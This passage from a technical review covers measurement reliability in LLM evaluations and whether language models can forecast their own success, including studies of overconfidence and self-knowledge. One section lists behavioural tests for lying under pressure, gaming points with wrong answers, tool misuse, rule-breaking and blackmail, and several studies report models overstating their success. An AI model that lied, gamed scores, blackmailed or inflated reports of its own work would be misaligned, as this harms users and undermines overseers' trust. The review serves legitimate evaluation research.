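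Topics can differ too. In Messing's safety data, the run-to-run variance of judges' verdicts was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes.

Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, proposes estimating variance components separately for different kinds of response. Gui tested this on 600 exam essays, each scored by 24 automated scoring systems. The essays were divided into three groups by how unpredictable their words were, which is a property of the text rather than a level of performance. The dependability coefficient Φ fell from 0.88 to 0.87 to 0.84 as the words became less predictable. The least predictable group needed 16 scoring systems to reach a Φ of 0.80, while the other two needed 12 each.

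Accuracy showed no such decline, with average gaps between automated and human marks of 1.63, 1.63 and 1.64 points on a 15-point scale. The decline in Φ was small, however, and when Gui formed the groups from word statistics alone, the interval for the difference between the extreme groups just included zero. Φ can also fall because the essays in a group are more alike, so comparing the error variances would test more directly whether the noise differs.

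A larger problem appeared when Gui applied the procedure to another year's exam. Eρ² was almost unchanged (0.77 in both years), but Φ dropped from 0.76 to 0.53 because the scoring systems raised or lowered their marks by different amounts on the new essays. The second sample had only 78 candidates, so the lower Φ is a rough estimate. Still, a forecast of the candidates' marks could have failed badly on the new exam even if a forecast of which candidates would score highest held up.

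### Reliability and validity

All these remedies address whether a measurement would come out the same again, rather than its validity, which is whether it supports the claim someone wants to make. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook quoted earlier, points out that people almost never care about the particular items in a benchmark, and report the score because they expect it to generalize beyond them.

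Raising reliability may improve validity only slightly. On a set of machine-written summaries, Anand increased the number of items from 10 to 50 and the number of judges from one to nine. Reliability (Eρ²) rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The larger panel was no better at identifying the experts' three favorite systems, which were identified at most 32% of the time with any design, against 19% by chance.

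A test can also measure the wrong thing. The scaffolding study registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, but they turned out to test factual recall. Even if the models' answers had been perfectly repeatable and a forecast of the scores perfectly accurate, neither would have shown how sycophantic the models were.

A flaw in the grading can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. In Anand's data, response length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, so a forecaster who knew only which systems write long responses could predict some of the differences in their grades. These forecasts would still look accurate when checked against more grades from the same judges, so the check has to use a measure of quality that doesn't reward length.

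## How stable is a model's forecast when the question is repeated or reworded?

A model's forecast is a measurement, like its evaluation score, and it might change when an evaluator rewords the question, asks for a label instead of a number, or repeats the same question. This noise weakens the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, as Spearman's attenuation formula describes. In most studies of the problem, researchers ask models how confident they are in an answer they have just given. This is not quite a forecast, because the model has already answered, so some of the findings apply to forecasts better than others do.

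### The variance components of a forecast

The elicitation wording has two parts, the phrasing of the question and the response scale, which might run from 0 to 100 or be a list of verbal labels. The seed is a third facet. Write i for an item, q for a phrasing and r for a response scale. Each repeat is a fresh random draw, so the seed goes into the residual:

F(iqr) = μ + φ(i) + φ(q) + φ(r) + φ(qr) + φ(iq) + φ(ir) + φ(iqr,e)

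The terms φ(q), φ(r) and φ(qr) move every item's forecast by the same amount. They change calibration and the Brier score but have no effect on AUROC or on correlations. The last three terms differ from item to item, so they can change which items get the higher forecasts. Here is an invented example, with φ(qr) set to zero:

| Source | Component | Typical size | Effect on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
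| Item | 0.006 | 8 points | None, since this is the signal |
| Phrasing | 0.001 | 3 points | Shifts all equally |
| Response scale | 0.004 | 6 points | Shifts all equally |
| Item × phrasing | 0.001 | 3 points | Can reorder items |
| Item × scale | 0.005 | 7 points | Can reorder items |
| Seed and other error | 0.001 | 3 points | Can reorder items |

If an evaluator collects two sets of forecasts with different phrasings but the same scale, the sets share the item component and the item-scale interaction, so their expected correlation is (0.006 + 0.005)/0.013 = 0.85. If the scale also differs, they share only the item component, and the expected correlation drops to 0.006/0.013 = 0.46. Both figures are generalizability coefficients for a single forecast, but the higher one treats the scale as fixed.

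The correlation also depends on how much the forecasts differ between items. If the model gave nearly every item the same forecast, so that the item component and the item-scale interaction were a tenth as large, the correlation would fall from 0.85 to 0.0011/0.0031 = 0.35. It would fall because there was less signal, with the noise unchanged. Psychologists call this restriction of range.

An interaction between item and scale doesn't always change how the items rank. If two scales differ only in how widely they spread the forecasts, the linear model needs an item-scale term to describe the difference, but the ranking stays the same.

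### Two studies that disagree

Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, about their confidence in three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. The questions covered three tiers of factual recall and three of mathematics. The researchers had decided beforehand that the formats should have rank correlations of at least 0.60, but the correlations were 0.126 between integers and labels, 0.247 between labels and passing, and −0.069 between integers and passing.

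*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) found much better agreement. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 100 factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence, and the other told it to accompany the answer with a confidence score. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude, or 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web. With 100 questions, the true correlations could plausibly range from about 0.77 to 0.92, so sampling error doesn't explain the conflict.

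Kale's two prompts used the same scale and almost the same words, whereas Ghosh and colleagues changed the scale every time. In the invented example, changing the scale removes almost half of the correlation but still leaves 0.46, so a change of scale would have to lower the correlation much more than this to explain values near zero.

Clustering at the top of the scale explains some of the rest. Of the 15,000 integer answers that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule for passing, the expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p) points, where p is the model's probability of being right. This is positive whenever p is above 2/3, so a model that was really 90% confident should always have answered. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the items they rated 90 or higher. Even if they had also passed on every item they rated below 90, the correlation between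 rating an item 90 or higher and answering it would have been only about 0.5.

Pooling might explain the negative correlation of −0.069 (95% interval −0.111 to −0.030), which the pile-up can't produce by itself. If the calculation combines all five models, and the models with higher stated numbers also pass more often, the overall correlation can be negative even though each model is consistent with itself.

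The two studies also used different correlation coefficients. Kale used Pearson's, which depends on the size of the differences, and Ghosh and colleagues used Spearman's, which depends on ranks. For example, suppose ten of 100 questions get a confidence of 0.20 under both phrasings, while the other 90 switch at random between 0.90 and 0.95. Pearson's correlation is 0.99, because the ten low scores account for most of the variation. Spearman's is only 0.33, because the random switching determines most of the ranking. Answers that cluster near the top of the scale can therefore look very stable or very unstable, depending on the coefficient.

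### Rewording the task and rewording the confidence question

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of changing the task prompt and changing the confidence question. Models answered factual questions from four datasets and then stated their confidence. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each question's stated confidence across prompts, averaged these values over all questions and subtracted the average from 1.

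Stated confidence typically varied by 1.4 points across ten versions of the instruction to answer (average 0.986) and by 8.7 points across seven versions of the confidence question (average 0.913). Rewording the confidence question therefore changed stated confidence about six times as much as rewording the instruction to answer. The 1.4-point figure excludes prompts that changed the meaning of the answer, which made up 12% to 36% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Rewording a task can therefore shift confidence by more than 1.4 points if it also changes what the model answers.

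This index combines shifts that affect all items with changes that reorder them. In the invented example, the variance components other than the item component sum to 0.012, a standard deviation of 11 points, so the index would be about 0.89. The index also doesn't measure whether the forecasts contain any signal. Xia and colleagues point out that an estimator that always gives the same number is perfectly stable. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, stated confidence scored 0.98 when the instruction to answer changed, but its expected calibration error was 0.61.

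High averages can also hide extreme cases. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions. Its stated confidence was 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five.

The correlations between the seven confidence questions help resolve the conflict between Ghosh and Kale. Three of the questions asked for a probability on a different numerical range (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two asked the model to choose from 13 expressions such as "about even" and "highly likely". Confidence scores were more closely correlated when only the range or a single word changed than when the question switched to verbal expressions. Larger models were also steadier than those with up to 32 billion parameters, which had particular trouble when the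 expressions came as a lettered multiple-choice list.

Ghosh and colleagues tested small models and switched the answer format from numbers to labels or decisions, the conditions under which Xia and colleagues found the least agreement. Kale tested frontier models with a minor rephrasing. The two results probably lie near opposite ends of a range, and neither is typical of models in general. The effects of size and format are still hard to separate because none of these studies tested a frontier model on the three formats from the Qwen experiment. However, *Beyond Confidence* reports that models' self-ratings held up when a verbal scale replaced the numerical one.

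Evidence from a small model suggests that rewording a confidence question changes how strongly internal components inflate the model's confidence more than it changes which components are responsible. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified the components most responsible for inflated confidence in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Under three other phrasings, three or four of the top five components remained the same, but the average effect ranged from about half to one and a half times the original.

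### Round numbers

When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, models mostly repeat a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence in answers to 3,136 questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. The most common value was 95 for GPT-5.2 and 90 for the two Llama 4 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of the questions, so the clustering isn't limited to small models.

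Rounding can hide or magnify the effect of a new phrasing. When a model is close to switching from 95 to 90, a trivial change in the question may lower its forecast by five points, while a larger change may have no effect on an item where the model is at 95 and not close to switching.

When a model gives many questions the same rating, that rating also carries little information about individual questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions it rated 100 and on 78% of all questions, so a rating of 100 was almost uninformative. These figures are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for the same model. If the percentages and the AUROC all came from one pooled set of questions, the AUROC could be at most about 0.57. They are averages over three datasets, which raises that limit, but probably not to 0.79.

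When Dai and Wang then raised the lower end of the scale from 0 to 60, the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. To compare scales, the researchers convert each answer to its position between the two ends. An answer of 90 is 0.90 on the original scale but 0.75 on a scale from 60 to 100, and 95 falls from 0.95 to 0.875. A model that repeats the same numbers on the new scale will therefore seem less confident, and its forecasts will seem more spread out, although their order is the same. Models also kept favoring round numbers on irregular scales such as 0 to 73.

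Dai and Wang got the best results with a confidence scale from 0 to 20. They judged the results by meta-d′, which indicates how well high confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and by the ratio of meta-d′ to a measure of performance on the task itself. With this scale, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick.

The ratio deserves little weight here. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that it is meaningful only if the task involves a choice between two alternatives. Otherwise, its numerator and denominator both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, as they do in Dai and Wang's calculation, and the ratio no longer measures how efficiently the model monitors itself. The numerator alone still favors the 0-to-20 scale, but only slightly for GPT-5.2 (1.92 against 1.84).

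### Confidence from token probabilities

Cacioli avoids the round numbers by using the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. These probabilities are continuous, but they depend on the text before the answer, just as a stated forecast depends on the wording used to elicit it.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured this dependence in 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness the same, and changed only the text before the answer. In one version that text was the bare question, and in another it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

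The average token probability rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. Its average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, with increases in all 20 combinations. The context therefore changed both the level of the scores and the order of the answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, between the two token probability figures, so which method appears to rank answers better depends on the context chosen.

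Most of the change came from the instructions. Moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply barely affected the comparison between the two methods. An instruction to give only a short guess alone reversed the result on average, even though it did not mention confidence.

Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers to rate. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, confidence was 11.4 points higher for the standard form than for the first alternative, although both were correct. The standard form was also closer to the way the models usually answered. Confidence was only 5.6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. A model's confidence in an answer it didn't write can therefore depend more on the answer's form than on whether it is correct.

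### Asking about effort or ability

Replacing "confidence" with "certainty" only rewords a question, but replacing it with "effort" changes what the question asks about. In Kishore's terms, the second change creates a new instrument. Differences between the "confidence" and "effort" ratings are therefore not noise from phrasing, and the "effort" question may even work better.

*Beyond Confidence* had 12 models work on 38 tasks and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including confidence, the effort required and their own ability. Low effort counted as a prediction of success. Each model's most predictive rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 AUROC points, depending on task difficulty and model type. Some of this gain comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Still, effort and ability were repeatedly the best predictors. Effort led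 mostly on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on recall.

The advantage was less consistent when the models judged themselves before answering. In this test, they reflected on one quality and then decided whether to answer or abstain. The score is F1, which is high when a model abstains on most of the items it would get wrong and few of those it would get right.

| Model | Reflecting on confidence | Reflecting on effort |
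|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.487 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.468 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.419 | 0.425 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.176 | 0.060 |

The test result depends on both how good a model's judgment is and whether the model acts on it. Some models gave informative ratings beforehand but then answered nearly every question.

### Screening out uninformative responses

Some models give responses that are almost unrelated to the item. Including these models in an average can make forecasts look less informative than most of them are. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapts a remedy from personality testing, where psychologists check for careless or distorted response patterns before interpreting a person's answers.

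Cacioli tested 20 models on 524 items. After answering each item, a model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was correct. A model fails the screen if it keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its correct ones, or withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones. It also fails if it withdraws at least half of its answers on items where nearly all the models keep theirs. Four models failed: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B.

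Among the 16 models that passed, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged 0.18. Among the four that failed, it averaged −0.20, with DeepSeek-R1 at −0.80 and the other three averaging roughly zero. On about a third of all items, DeepSeek-R1 both withdrew an answer and bet on it, so two ways of asking about the same answer produced opposite judgments.

The screen only catches extreme patterns. A simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed, although its choices contained no information. Most of the criteria also require knowing which answers were right, so an evaluator should screen on one set of items and test the forecasts on another. Otherwise, the screen selects for models whose forecasts happened to do well.

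Unreadable responses remove data less visibly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and some prompt variants yielded no readable confidence. Its overconfidence analysis includes only variants that produced a readable value at least 80% of the time. This is reasonable for studying calibration, but a variance component estimated from the remaining variants would be too small for someone whose own prompts might fail similarly. Messing's exclusion of the fifth MMLU wording raised the same problem for outcomes.

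### Before and after the answer

A self-forecast comes before the attempt, but most of the confidence ratings above came with the answer or after it. The Brier floor derived earlier applies only to forecasts made before the attempt, because later judgments can use information about how the run turned out. After answering, a model that recognizes its own mistakes could assign a probability of 1 to its right answers and 0 to its wrong ones, for a Brier score of zero.

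In practice, models seem to use little of this information. Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that stated confidence differed by only 3 to 8 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The small gap that Kim and Kang found between correct and plausible wrong answers also suggests this. If confidence stated after answering depends mainly on the question, it may behave much like a forecast made before answering.

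Cacioli's results suggest otherwise. In 12 of the 20 models, the response patterns before and after answering were inconsistent. Several models withdrew 28% to 60% of their wrong answers afterwards but were not similarly cautious when they had to choose in advance whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. However, the advance choices used different items from the main test, so the comparison mixes the effects of timing and of the questions. The Qwen experiment may mix effects in a similar way, since choosing between answering and passing is closer to a forecast than rating a finished answer is.

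Findings about the response scale are the most likely to carry over to forecasts made before an attempt, because a model that often gives 95 when it rates an answer probably also does so when it forecasts whether it will succeed. Findings about an answer's spelling or its token probabilities can't carry over, because no answer exists yet. The effect of phrasing could be larger or smaller before the attempt. The prompt then contains the question but no answer, so the wording of the forecast request makes up a larger share of it.

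The seed component is the least certain. Kale, Dai and Wang, and Kim and Kang all removed most of the randomness from the models' outputs, and Cacioli ran the 20-model test only once. Xia and colleagues come closest to an estimate. When they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, stated confidence typically varied by no more than 2 points between answers with the same meaning. But this measures the effect of redrawing the answer, and asking for the forecast again could add more variation. For forecasts made in advance, Blandfort and Pawar found good split-half agreement in models' predictions of their own behavior. Those predictions were rates for whole evaluations, so they don't show how stable a forecast for a single item would be.

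## Do models know how well they will do?

Language models forecast their own success poorly, even after allowing for noise. Their forecasts are usually too high and only weakly separate the problems a model will solve from those it won't. Much of their accuracy seems to come from a general sense of which problems are hard for language models, rather than from knowledge of the particular model making the forecast.

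It helps to separate the constant part of a forecaster's error from the rest. With F for the forecast and P for the true probability of success, as before, the forecaster's own squared error splits into

average of (F − P)² = (average F − average P)² + variance of (F − P)

The squared difference between the mean forecast and the success rate is the constant bias, which an evaluator could remove by subtracting the same number from every forecast. The variance comes from errors that differ between items, such as forecasts that are too high for some and too low for others. With hundreds of items, luck mostly averages out of the difference between the means, so constant bias is easy to detect even with one run per item. But luck in single runs lowers AUROC and correlations however many items there are, so a low value of either is hard to interpret without a noise ceiling.

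### Overconfidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut) reports both kinds of error in its coding experiment. Every model was overconfident, and luck explains little of this, because with 1,140 problems the standard error of a model's success rate is at most 1.5 percentage points. Most models still ranked problems better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

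*Blind Spots* removes more of the noise because it averages five forecasts per task and compares the average with the results of 32 attempts. It tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two models with 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results for 100 command-line tasks. The table's last two columns follow from the others because removing a constant bias lowers the Brier score by the square of the bias, and forecasting the overall success rate p for every task gives a score of p(1 − p).

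| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score without constant bias | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

All three models did worse than the constant forecast, and removing their bias only brings them roughly level with it. They may still rank tasks better than chance, since forecasts that vary too much from task to task can cancel the Brier score improvement that comes from good ranking. *Blind Spots* reports no AUROC or correlation that would settle this. Some forecast errors are too large to be bad luck. On a harder benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed in all 32 attempts.

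The size of the bias also depends on the harness, the software through which the model works. The forecast prompt mentioned only "a terminal environment", not a specific harness. GLM-5.2's mean forecast was about 86%, and in separate runs with four harnesses its average score ranged from 73% to 84%, so it could look overconfident by anywhere from 2 to 13 points. Qwen3.5-9B's mean forecast was about 80%, and it never scored above 43% with any harness, so it was overconfident whichever one it used.

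Predicted and actual success can differ greatly on harder software tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires substantial changes to existing software. For each attempt, two other agents built on the same model as the coding agent made estimates. One read the task and the code beforehand, without running anything, and estimated the chance of success. The other reviewed the finished patch and estimated whether it was correct.

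| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate after the attempt | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The paper's headline comparison, 77% predicted against 22% achieved, uses Gemini's reviews of finished patches, not forecasts. Gemini's forecasts before the attempt were even higher, averaging 99%. The standard error of a 22% success rate on 100 tasks is about 4 points, so noise can't explain a gap this large.

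The evidence about ranking is much weaker. The 95% interval for the AUROC before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. A hundred tasks are enough to show overconfidence but too few to show whether these agents can rank tasks at all. All three agents ranked tasks slightly better before the attempt than after it, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that ranking gets worse because a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer.

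Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches. The average drop was 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, and AUROC did not improve. Recalibrating GPT's original estimates reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the new prompt. But this calibration is of little use, because with an AUROC of 0.58, recalibration mostly moves every estimate close to the overall success rate of 35%.

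For Gemini and Claude, the new prompt lowered estimates more for failed patches than for working ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). Their AUROC rose to 0.57 and 0.64, respectively, but with so few tasks this improvement in ranking could be due to chance.

### When failure costs money

Removing a constant bias can be valuable if a model already has some ability to rank tasks. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar for success or lose a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. The expected profit per contract is then

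0.5 × (share of feasible contracts accepted − share of infeasible contracts accepted)

A model that accepts every contract makes nothing, while a perfect forecaster makes 50 cents per contract. Suppose a model's forecasts are somewhat higher for feasible contracts than for infeasible ones, but all of them are above 50%. If the model acts on these forecasts, it accepts every contract and earns nothing from its ability to rank them. If it became more cautious and accepted 65% of the feasible contracts and 35% of the infeasible ones, it would make 15 cents per contract without ranking them any better.

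Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way. The results of earlier contracts stayed in its prompt, and by the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's prompt also included its past failures, but its acceptance rate hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, even after the model had failed about half of the contracts it had seen.

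The models' decisions were broadly consistent with their stated forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts were meaningful. Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much further than its forecasts did. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, because a cautious model accepts only when its forecast is well above 50%, so even a small drop in its forecasts can make it turn down many contracts.

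### Forecasts during a long task

An agent's forecasts don't reliably improve as it works, even though it gains information. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after the models submitted their work than after the first call for only four of the ten.

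The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in a task and later fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first separated successes from failures. It then grew slowly on tasks they would fail, which closed the gap. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar bias in long tasks. Agents succeeded only 31% of the time, but their mean confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% by the end. The expected calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.34 over the same period. At both points it equaled the difference between mean confidence and the success rate, which happens only when no bin's mean confidence is below its success rate.

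A model can become less confident without getting better at predicting which attempts will succeed. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each attempt, its average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. The average must have matched the true success rate of 27% at some point between the last two checks, and an evaluator who looked only at averages at that point would have found no bias. But the AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, so the estimates gave almost no information about which attempts would succeed. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in successful attempts than in failed ones.

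In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, eight models that process both images and text carried out physical tasks, such as putting a key on a table, in simulated homes and offices. Their forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the work went on, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had already completed and often failed to notice when an earlier step had been undone.

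Forecasts during a task are also harder to score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given what has happened so far. It warns that a score pooled over all steps and tasks mixes foresight with differences in task difficulty and in how far along the agent is. For example, if failed attempts tend to take more steps, an agent could get an AUROC above 0.5 by lowering its forecast a little at every step, whatever happened in the task.

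### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

A forecast can be informative without involving any self-knowledge, because some problems are hard for nearly all language models. Blandfort and Pawar tested for this by asking models the same questions about themselves and about capable AI agents in general. They used twelve models and nine evaluations. Eight of the evaluations measure behavior:

- demographic bias
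- misuse of tools under pressure
- giving up a correct answer when a user objects
- choosing wrong answers that earn more points
- breaking an airline's rules
- handing airline customers over to a human
- lying under pressure
- serious misconduct, such as blackmail

Only the ninth evaluation, accuracy in different MMLU subjects, measures capability. Each evaluation covers a set of conditions, such as subjects or scenarios, and the correlations show how well predicted rates matched measured rates across them.

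| What the model saw | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Showing the items improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. When the items were shown, the paired difference between the two questions was −0.03 (interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any benefit from asking about the model itself is probably no larger than 0.03. Records of a model's own behavior in other conditions raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records, so the useful information evidently came from the records and not from any special access to the model they described.

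Noise explains little of this failure, since the median prediction made with the items in view reached only 27% of its noise ceiling. The predictions had a split-half reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, so their noise could have lowered the correlations by at most about 11%.

A model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.24 with its behavior, while the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35 with that same behavior. This comparison favors the group because averaging cancels the quirks of individual forecasters. In a fairer comparison between single forecasters, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with another model's, so self-knowledge can explain very little of the correlation.

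How much this result means depends on how much of a model's behavior is specific to that model. To estimate this share, Blandfort and Pawar correlated the model's rates with the average of the other models' rates, divided the correlation by the noise ceiling, squared the quotient and subtracted the square from 1. The share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules, so a self-aware model would have had plenty to report. When models were shown the items, their predictions of rule-breaking correlated with their behavior at only 0.11. However, they saw only the start of each conversation, so part of the difficulty was predicting how the customer would respond.

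For accuracy in MMLU subjects, the specific share was only about 0.04. Models largely agree on which subjects are hard, so a forecaster needs to know almost nothing beyond how hard each subject is for models in general. Once the models saw the questions, they forecast relatively well, with a correlation of 0.43 when forecasting for themselves and 0.40 when forecasting for AI agents in general. This is the only one of the nine evaluations about success, and it was the least able to detect self-knowledge. It also concerns the ranking of whole subjects, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for single questions.

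Asking models to predict their own results, rather than those of AI agents in general, mainly shifted the predictions up or down. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for agents in general. On the capability evaluation, they predicted accuracy 7 points higher for themselves but still underestimated their accuracy by 8 points. After seeing the questions, they overestimated it by 7 points. Overconfidence about success is therefore common but not universal.

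A small advantage for self-prediction can easily arise by chance. In the data that Blandfort and Pawar used to develop their methods, models' predictions about MMLU subjects matched their own accuracy better than other models' accuracy, by 0.17. They registered this advantage as a prediction for the final test, where it shrank to 0.03. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves either. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-predictions and behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones (interval −0.12 to 0.17).

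### A shared sense of difficulty

The best evidence on predicting success on single questions comes from Moran and Whiting (2026), *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks before attempting them. The analysis assumes that a model says yes when its underlying confidence passes a threshold, so two models can rank questions the same way by difficulty even if one says yes far more often.

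On SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, the researchers found that one common factor accounts for about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence. The models differed mainly in their thresholds. In generalizability theory's terms, the forecasts had large main effects for items and models but little interaction between them. A model would need that interaction to forecast that it will succeed where others fail.

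The models' shared pattern of confidence only partly matched their shared pattern of performance. Across all SQuAD questions, the common factor in confidence correlated at 0.59 with the common factor in performance. When Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. Some of this drop is inevitable, because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty.

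They also tested the interaction directly, by checking whether Claude is more likely to get a question right when it predicts that it can answer and Gemini predicts that it can't. On SQuAD, differences in confidence had an average rank correlation of only 0.037 with differences in performance. This association disappeared for pairs of models with similar accuracy.

Moran and Whiting didn't estimate a noise ceiling for this test, which matters because differences between models are noisier than the scores themselves. In the earlier example of two coding models, if their success rates correlate at 0.7, the true differences have a variance of 45 and the noise has a variance of 50. A perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of about √(45/95) = 0.69. Rank correlations are on a slightly different scale, and the yes-or-no forecasts add more noise. Still, the noise would have to be far greater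 than this for models with much self-knowledge to reach a correlation of only 0.037.

In mathematics, differences in confidence did predict differences in performance, even between models of similar accuracy, but the effect came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, many reasoning models had solved it before answering. A trial run is a legitimate basis for a forecast, but it takes about as much computation as the attempt it is meant to predict. Barkan and colleagues had switched off hidden reasoning in their single-step experiments to prevent this.

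Moran and Whiting checked whether unstable yes-or-no answers were the cause by asking one or two models per benchmark the same question 20 times. In six of seven tests, the average answer of all the models predicted a model's successes better than the model's own average over the 20 repeats. For GPT-4o on mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.74 for the group and 0.63 for GPT-4o alone. Averaging one model's repeated answers removes seed noise, but averaging across models also reduces the effect of each model's consistent quirks. The group's forecasts are therefore more useful, but this doesn't prove that a model has no private knowledge of how well it will do.

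*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared models one to one and reached a similar conclusion. Each model judged whether its own answers and other models' answers were correct, both with and without special training. Models were not consistently better at judging their own answers. They made these judgments after the answers were given, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

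### Evidence for private knowledge

The main evidence for self-knowledge comes from experiments in which two models learn from the same examples. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict properties of its own responses, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained a different model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. If the examples contained all the information useful for these predictions, the two models should have predicted equally well.

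After training, each model predicted its own responses more accurately than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own responses with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Because the advantage held in both directions, one model being more capable can't explain it. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's responses leveled off at 35.2%.

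The trained models had also learned something about their own randomness. In one test, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each prompt and compared how often Llama predicted each possible second character of a response with how often it produced that character. The average gap was 8.7 points for Llama and 21.3 points for the other model. The training examples had contained only one response per prompt, so they didn't show how often alternatives would appear.

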